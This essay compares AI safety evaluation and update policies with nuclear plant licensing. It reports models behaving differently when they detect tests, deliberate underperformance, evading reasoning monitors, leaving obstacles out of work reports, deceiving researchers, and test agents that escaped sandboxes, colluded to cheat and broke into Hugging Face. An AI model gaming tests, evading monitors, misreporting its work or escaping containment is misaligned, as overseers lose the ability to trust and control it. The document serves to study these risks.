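Models are getting better at recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues found that it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use, and they warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

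A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To show that recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently. Most such evidence comes from artificial settings. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their release.

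Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a similar experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and their colleagues in India on ten models, most of them fairly old. The researchers gave each model everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. They compared how often the model followed the rule when a cue indicated that someone might monitor its answers and when a cue indicated that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

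A newer post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports how often Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, took a forbidden shortcut in a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model took it in 34% of attempts, which fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

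This change would be worrying if it held up across many tasks, but the comparison covered only one, and peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The author also picked the added sentence as the most "telling" of the changes to the instructions in an earlier post. A drop after an explicit announcement doesn't show how the model behaves when it has to work out for itself whether a situation is real.

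### Comparing tests with real use

The best evidence so far about deployed models is a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November, which Infobae reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared six models' results on a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. If models behave better when tested, these six should have done better on the test than in the Codex records. All six did worse, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

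The models often recognised the test, mentioning in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought it was meant to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, which would be a reason to ignore the warning.

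On this test, at least, recognizing the test made the models look less safe than they were. That error is on the cautious side, but if a score depends so much on guessing what the testers want, a new model could improve its score by guessing better, without behaving any better in real use. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

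There are several good reasons to be sceptical about what these results show. Almost any change to a model's instructions changes its answers, so a model that responds to a sentence about monitoring may be reacting to the change in wording rather than to the monitoring. Researchers have often had to tell models that they were being tested, or that a high score would have bad consequences for them, before strategic behaviour appeared. Bengio and colleagues say that such behaviour may not generalise to real deployment, where current systems do not show it consistently. Even in the laboratory, the models usually fail in basic ways or researchers catch them. Some experts doubt that AI systems will ever have the abilities needed to escape human control.

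The worry about strategic models can be tested, because comparisons like Hsu and Arnesen's could have shown models behaving worse in real use than in tests, and did not. A sceptic could also object that the worry is impossible to refute, since a model that does badly on a safety test looks dangerous and even one that does well may have noticed the test, but these comparisons answer that objection.

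Such a comparison needs behaviour that is common in ordinary work. Programmers give warnings all the time, but a developer can't hold off until real terrorists have used a model and then compare how much it helped them with its score on a biology test. For dangerous capabilities, the case for expecting strategic underperformance therefore still rests on constructed experiments and on the trend in evaluation awareness. Such underperformance is plausible enough to plan for, but nobody has shown that a released model hid a dangerous ability from its developer.

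Developers can also use tests that adapt to the model. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with auditing agents, which are AI systems given a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. This auditing is closer to the NRC's mock attacks than to a list of postulated accidents. But according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the auditors' findings depend on their access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. OpenAI says it wants to know how models will behave "across far more situations than we can ever test".

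### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case that depends directly on how much such tests can prove. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
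2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

If this works, nobody has to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reviewers spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the argument. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

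The reviewers doubted the first step because people have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The damage came from access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because it falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike case is still enough to put the first step in doubt.

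For the second step, the reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked high-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. They also pointed out that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.

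Some invented numbers show how much this last point could matter. Suppose that before a test, a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. A model without the ability scores low 95% of the time, and a model that has it and does its best scores low 10% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model lacks the ability is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a model with the ability would deliberately score low. Such a model would then score low 55% of the time overall, and the same low score would support a much weaker conclusion:

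0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 63%

The reviewers did not publish figures like these because they considered the necessary estimates highly subjective. That is a fair reason, but it also shows how far the field is from pipe-break analysis, in which engineers can compare their calculations with experiments and don't have to consider whether a pipe behaves differently when inspectors are present.

Barrett and colleagues did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro was scheming or sandbagging. They judged the safety case by the standards for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it only as research. They praised the company for making the argument public and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. They also raised an objection that would apply to any developer. They think experience in other safety-critical industries suggests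 that observing an opaque model's behavior can't provide enough assurance by itself when a mistake could be catastrophic.

### When the test starts the accident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated environments during internal tests of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its released products have because it wanted to know what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on those products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

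*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model running in a separate environment, found a way to communicate and helped one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week, so they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach.

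The known damage was small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected and the agents' efforts did not improve their scores, but it called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

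The incident is poor evidence that models hide their abilities, since these agents were trying too hard to pass. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the agents had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The design of the test probably contributed to their behavior. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible.

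California has alleged other such cases. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its complaint claims the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent got out of its isolated environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

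The Chernobyl accident also happened during a safety test. On 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether the slowing turbine could supply the cooling pumps after a loss of power until the diesel generators started. They disconnected the emergency cooling system and blocked some of the automatic shutdown signals so the test could go ahead. They also ran the reactor at a much lower power than planned, which made it unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the design of the control rods made the power rise at first, and the reactor exploded.

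Before both the Chernobyl accident and the July 2026 OpenAI incident, people had reduced protections for the sake of a test. Chernobyl did far more harm, killing about 30 workers and firefighters within months and forcing more than 100,000 people to leave their homes. But the missing protections may have mattered less there. The IAEA's advisers later put more of the blame on the reactor's design and thought that disconnecting the emergency cooling had probably not affected the outcome. If OpenAI is right about its guardrails, leaving them off was a much more direct cause of the 2026 incident.

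Nuclear engineers can often avoid this danger by testing something less hazardous than a power plant. The Idaho researchers tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model, so the failure released no radiation. AI evaluators have no good equivalent, because a smaller model might lack the ability they want to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that testing for some risks may require prompting a model to take part in dangerous activities. A developer can isolate the model more securely, as OpenAI says it is now doing. But a list of accidents that starts at release leaves out earlier testing, when the developer has deliberately removed some of the safeguards.

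## How long a safety finding stays valid: fixed plants and updated systems

A safety finding describes a system as it was when it was analysed. In both nuclear power and AI, the finding's value depends on what has changed since then and whether anyone has checked the changes. An American nuclear plant's first licence can last 40 years, during which the operator replaces equipment and rewrites procedures. An AI developer may release a new leading model only two months after the last one.

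### How a plant's analysis keeps up with the plant

An operator applying for a licence submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design, its operating limits and its expected response to postulated accidents. The report is the core of the plant's licensing basis, the set of requirements and written commitments the plant must meet. The NRC's *Periodic Safety Review*, a paper for an international review of the agency's work, lists updating the licensing basis every two years as one of the agency's safeguards.

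Section 50.59, which appears in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets out which changes an operator can make without asking the NRC first. It covers changes to equipment and written procedures that affect what a part of the plant has to do, how staff control it, or the analysis showing that it will work. The operator needs a licence amendment beforehand if the change would alter the technical specifications (binding limits in the licence) or meet any of eight criteria. In condensed form, they ask whether the change would:

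- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an analysed accident would happen, or in how likely important equipment is to malfunction;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of analysis in the safety report.

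Suppose an operator wants to replace the pumps that spray water into the containment building to lower the pressure after an accident. The new pumps start a few seconds later, so the calculated peak pressure rises from 45 to 46 pounds per square inch, against a design limit of 50. The operator can go ahead without approval if the change meets none of the other criteria for requiring it. The change needs approval if the new figure is 51, or if both pumps now use the same software and one error could stop them together in a way the report doesn't cover. If engineers got the figure of 46 only by switching to a more lenient method of calculation, that switch also needs approval.

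An operator that decides it doesn't need approval for a change must still write down why. It sends the NRC a summary of these evaluations at least every 24 months and keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

The rule has two weak points. The operator compares each change with the safety report as updated for earlier changes, so many minimal increases could add up to a large one. The rule also applies only when the operator changes something. It would not have made TEPCO act on its revised tsunami estimates, because the plant had stayed the same.

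Periodic safety reviews address both problems. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes a review that typically takes place every ten years. Staff compare the plant with current standards in 14 areas, including ageing, outside hazards, human factors and experience at other plants, and consider the combined effect of past modifications. According to the NRC, most countries other than the United States require these reviews instead of setting a fixed end date for a licence.

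The NRC considered a similar review in the early 1990s but decided that its existing oversight was enough, partly because its inspectors work full-time at every plant. It can also order changes to existing plants, known as backfits. If a backfit isn't needed for adequate protection or to comply with existing rules, the agency must show that it would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. This gives owners some protection from constantly changing standards, but it also allows old plants to fall short of the standards for new ones.

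In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening section 50.59. POWER reports that the proposal would let operators use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They could also adopt some new methods of analysis without approval, as long as they validated them through an NRC-approved programme. At present an operator may need a licence amendment to use a better computer model, just because it differs from the one in its report. The change was apparently still a proposal in October, since FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency calling a different rule its first major change to the reactor regulations under the same presidential order.

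### Eight models in eleven weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and more releases followed quickly. Most of the later dates in the table come from OpenAI's list of releases.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol |
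| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, for vetted customers |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The last eight models in the table came out within eleven weeks. A nuclear operator may go 24 months between reports on its changes, and the whole table covers less than a third of that time.

Many of these releases were no more capable than the best earlier model. OpenAI presents GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the standard price. At that price, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy five times as much output of almost the same quality, which matters when success depends on the number of attempts. A developer who considers only capability might reasonably see little need to repeat every dangerous-capability evaluation for such a model.

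Other releases clearly did need a new safety finding. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only "High". OpenAI researchers used the new model to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, more than half of them previously unknown. Applying the old rating to the new model would have badly understated its capabilities.

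### Changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can make an AI system much more capable without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems as "orchestrations" of models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators. A safety finding about the model covers only one of these parts.

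METR notes that the tools, prompts and computing budgets testers use for elicitation can also improve a released model. New surrounding software and added memory can do the same. A system that retains earlier conversations can help with a project for weeks, while a filter that checks each conversation separately may never detect the whole plan.

Speed and access also affect how long a safety finding stays valid. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI introduced an "Ultrafast" mode that produces output up to 4.5 times faster than usual, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI also began offering GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October, about a month after the first GPT-6 model came out.

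Customers make some of these changes themselves. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises them on adjusting how much reasoning a model does, improving its instructions and coordinating its tools. A developer can't test every combination its customers will build. A reactor's operator, by contrast, controls the whole plant, and section 50.59 requires it to check a change in how staff run a pump even if the pump stays the same.

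### How long a margin lasts

A developer whose model scores well below a capability threshold might want to know how long the gap will last. If C is the measured capability, T is the threshold and capability doubles every d months, the time until it reaches the threshold is:

t = d × log₂(T / C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the model's current capability and the threshold. If capability doubles every four months, a model at half the threshold has a margin of one doubling, or four months, and a model at a quarter of the threshold has two doublings, or eight months. The table repeats the calculation with the 89-day doubling time that METR found for the trend starting in 2024.

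| Measured capability | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the threshold | 8 months | 178 days, or about 6 months |
| Half the threshold | 4 months | 89 days, or about 3 months |
| 90% of the threshold | About 2½ weeks | About 2 weeks |

Weak elicitation uses up the margin quickly. If better prompts and tools would have doubled the measured score, a model that scores half the threshold has already reached it. The margin must also cover the time the developer needs to run the tests and decide how to respond to the results.

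The same formula gives the score below which a fixed testing schedule works. If tests are six months apart, a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests, so its score must start below 35% of the threshold to stay under the threshold until the next test. If the capability doubles every 89 days, its score must start below about 24%.

These figures apply to a series of new models, since a model with fixed weights does not double its abilities every few months. A developer can use them to estimate how soon its next models might need stronger safeguards. The margin for a model already in use should shrink more slowly, as people find better ways of using it. If those improvements raised its capability by 50% a year, a model at half the threshold would reach it in about 1.7 years. Nobody knows the true rate, which could differ greatly between capabilities.

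A bigger problem is that METR's doubling time tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete, and task length is only a proxy for danger. A biological attack might depend on one short step that the attacker can't do alone, such as fixing a failed experiment. A model could improve at much longer programming tasks and still be unable to help with that step, or it could learn to help while its time horizon barely changed.

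Most thresholds also have no scale on which "half" can be measured. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help, and nobody can say what half of that would be. The calculation can show how quickly a margin could disappear, but a developer can't get a reliable expiry date from it.

### What makes a developer test again

By December 2025, nine of the twelve safety policies in METR's survey addressed when or how often to evaluate models. The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The other companies' triggers for evaluation differ considerably.

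Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model at its first public release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. OpenAI's policy covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, if its existing safeguards report doesn't address the risks at that threshold. This may include a change in how people can use an old model, such as letting customers train it further, or a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

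Other companies schedule re-evaluations partly by the calendar. Microsoft checks its models at least every six months for progress from further training and new tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic treated six months of improvements in further training and elicitation as enough reason for a full assessment. It used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much those improvements added.

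The EU's code of practice asks signatories to run quick tests at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, the number of people with access, the compute allowed for each task, or what the model can act on. A company must do a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and another if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

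California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The next table compares these triggers with section 50.59. The comparison is an interpretation, because neither the company policies nor the code of practice follows the nuclear rule.

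| Question | Section 50.59 | Developer policies and the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a change? | Anything that affects a design function, its control or the supporting analysis | Mainly new models and major updates; OpenAI's policy and the code also cover some changes in use |
| What is the baseline? | The updated safety analysis report | The company's last report on the model or its safeguards |
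| How big must the change be? | More than a minimal increase in risk | Usually a "meaningful", "material" or "significant" increase in capability |
| What about a new type of accident? | The operator needs approval | No direct equivalent, though new capabilities can trigger tests |
| What about a new method of analysis? | Usually needs approval | No trigger |
| Who decides? | The operator makes the first judgement, and the NRC approves larger changes | The company, though the AI Office receives reports under the code |
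| What if the change is too small? | The operator records its reasons | No general duty to record them |
| What if only outside knowledge changes? | Not covered; other rules or periodic reviews must deal with it | The code requires a new assessment if the old case no longer holds |

The EU code is better than section 50.59 in the last row of the table. If researchers published a technique that made existing models much more dangerous, the code would require a company to reconsider its assessment even if the company had changed nothing. Periodic review does this for a nuclear plant, but typically only once every ten years.

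The nuclear rule is stronger when a company decides not to test an update. If an AI company judges an update too small to matter, nobody outside the company may learn of that decision. A nuclear operator has to record its reasons for the same decision, and an inspector can later challenge them. Some of the AI triggers for testing are also circular, because a company can't tell that a small update is unexpectedly capable until it has tested it. Quick automated tests of every version would solve much of this problem, and Google DeepMind already uses automated benchmarks to look for unexpected increases in capability. But quick tests can easily miss an ability that takes effort to bring out.

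Section 50.59 also restricts changes to the method of analysis, which the AI triggers don't do. If a developer replaces a test and the score falls, an outsider may not know whether the model became safer or the test became easier. Developers do need to replace tests that have become too easy, but they could run the old and new tests once on the same model so that readers could compare the scores.

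Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate too much on the decision to release a model. They call safety cases "dynamic documents" and write that engineers in other safety-critical industries keep them up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. On this view, a developer that gives a system a new tool or a larger computing budget should revise its safety case, even if it decides not to repeat every test.

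More documents would not necessarily make anyone more careful. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. They also report that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. A company that releases eight models in eleven weeks could easily copy the same paragraph into eight files. Still, a short explanation of what changed and which tests the company skipped would take little work and give outsiders something to check.

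### Correcting a model in days

There is a strong case against worrying about frequent updates to hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability, it can tighten a filter, switch off a tool, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model. The correction reaches every user within days, provided the developer is willing to make it.

No reactor can change so quickly. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 showed that a single cause could damage several safety systems at once. The NRC issued new fire protection requirements in 1981, according to its paper on periodic review. The NRC can send warnings much faster, and in 2010 it told operators about a circuit breaker problem 17 days after the incident that revealed it. But operators still had to inspect and repair their own plants. They can stop a chain reaction in seconds, but the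 radioactive material remains and keeps producing heat.

An AI developer can also limit who faces a new risk. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and planned to expand access over the following weeks. A utility can start a new reactor at low power, but it can't choose which neighbours would be exposed to an accident.

Short-lived findings may prevent complacency. The legal figure for the tsunami at Fukushima stayed at 3.1 m for 45 years, and the licence did not require anyone to revisit it. An AI developer has a reason to test again with each model release, using methods researchers have invented since the last one. If it does so, its latest finding could be more reliable than a nuclear finding that people have trusted for decades.

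A quick repair removes a larger share of the exposure when somebody notices the problem early. Suppose it takes 40 days to notice a problem, ten to decide what to do and two to fix it, for a total exposure of 52 days. If the repair took 100 days, the total would be 150, so the quick repair removes about two-thirds of the exposure. If nobody notices the problem for a year, the totals are 377 and 475 days, and the quick repair removes only about a fifth.

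Some harm also can't be undone. If a model has given someone working instructions for a weapon, that person still has them after the model is withdrawn.

Correcting a fault also changes the system. Retraining a model to fix one fault can alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks, as Adelard warned, and a stricter filter may block security staff who need the model's help to repair a flaw. A nuclear operator must screen a repair under section 50.59 like any other change, but an urgent patch to an AI system may be too small to require new tests under the developer's policy. Going back to an earlier version is usually safer because the developer has already tested it, but that version may now have tools or computing budgets that it didn't have during the tests.

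The developer cannot apply any of these corrections to copies of a model whose weights it has published or somebody has stolen. It can release a safer successor, but it cannot make anyone switch.

A finding about an openly released model therefore has to remain valid for as long as people keep copies of it. OpenAI recognises part of this problem in its policy, which treats the release of weights as a significant change and says that testers should try further training if people outside the company will be able to do the same. The policy also describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Testers can try the best techniques available before release, but not those invented afterwards.

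## Whether test results breed complacency and how quickly errors are corrected

Being able to correct a hosted model quickly helps much less if a good test result makes people look less carefully at what the test left out. Developers publish their test results and base decisions on them, so outsiders can compare the results with the decisions.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had performed so well in early tests that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from only a general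 goal. OpenAI's rules then call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards of a Critical standard.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Called for stronger safeguards before release |
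| 3 September | The same | Released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with stronger protections |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra met the threshold | Released it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met it too | Released both with its "strongest safeguards yet" |

The August wording is cautious. OpenAI acted because its tests could not exclude the danger, much as a reactor applicant has to assume that the largest pipe breaks, even if that is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies similarly released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In these cases, the companies did not mistake an inconclusive test for proof of safety.

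But the finding did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI gathered more evidence and confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, and 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". By mid-November OpenAI had released at least five models at this level, counting GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's own example of a job for GPT-6.1 Terra is copying details from invoices into accounting software. People who work with the Critical rating may stop finding it alarming when it applies to a model used for bookkeeping, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

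With models at this level, the danger is complacency about the safeguards. OpenAI was fairly open about their weaknesses in the system card for GPT-6.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found them easier to jailbreak in some respects and adjusted their refusals in response.

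On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The increase in evaluation awareness gives this judgement some support.

A company can report a problem without its managers understanding what it means for a release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that system cards and safety cases may no longer show that anyone understands enough to decide whether to release a system, because people write and review them under time pressure and increasingly use AI to produce them. The paper proposes that whoever approves a release should write a statement of what they understand, and support it by showing that they can explain the safety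 argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on real decision makers.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. A "significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused at that point, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI paused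 training again after the escape of 20 September, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI also withheld a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done.

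GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. It leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra does, a weakness in one of the areas for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot test GPT-6.1 because OpenAI never released it.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in August. It also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Mills and Sabin add that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its staff followed its safety guardrails. That statement looks more like complacency than the pause does, because the company was assuming that the guardrails covered whatever might go wrong.

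In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) explains that the company first wanted to better protect its model weights from theft. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

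These decisions are evidence against complacency. Anthropic knew the risks of caution, since it had warned its investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. OpenAI gave up a planned release partly because of its own tests, whereas TEPCO took no interim measures when its own calculation showed that a tsunami could reach 15.7 m.

But most of the pauses followed bad news, so they are weak evidence about whether good test results breed complacency. A company might respond vigorously to every failed test and still ignore hazards that its tests do not cover. Anthropic's November delay is more informative because it did not follow an incident, although it came after several months of alarming reports about the whole industry.

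The delay was also modest. Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. At double speed, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks would be back on its old schedule after six more weeks of work. Anthropic did not stop all its work, but it promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. It also says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

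By then Anthropic had no binding promise to keep, because in February 2026 it had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This is weak evidence of complacency, since a company can drop a promise because of competition while still aware of the danger. But it makes future pauses depend more on what Anthropic's managers think at the time.

### Trusting the sandbox

The best evidence for complacency concerns sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers train and test models. OpenAI left its usual guardrails off during the July tests because it expected the models to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. OpenAI therefore relied on the sandbox at the stage when it had least reason to trust the models.

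After the July incident, OpenAI removed some of the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept others for logging, metrics and authentication. Later it had teams of AI agents attack the sandbox. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the remaining services. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no internet access.

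Other developers made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in a filing that four of its models had reached real computer systems during safety tests because an outside testing partner had left internet access on, contrary to instructions. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one of them, a model working on an impossible task gained administrator access to someone else's system and read an individual's personal data. KTVU reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when its Muse model got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems.

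The trust in sandboxes resembles the mistake with the relief valve at Three Mile Island. In both cases, people relaxed one protection because they trusted another. It is less clear that developers trusted the sandboxes because the sandboxes had passed a test. Developers seem to have relied on the design and the instructions, so the problem may have been too little testing of the sandbox rather than too much confidence in a test.

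OpenAI has since started to treat training as needing its own evidence of safety. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, some of which are meant to limit harm or alert staff after another layer fails.

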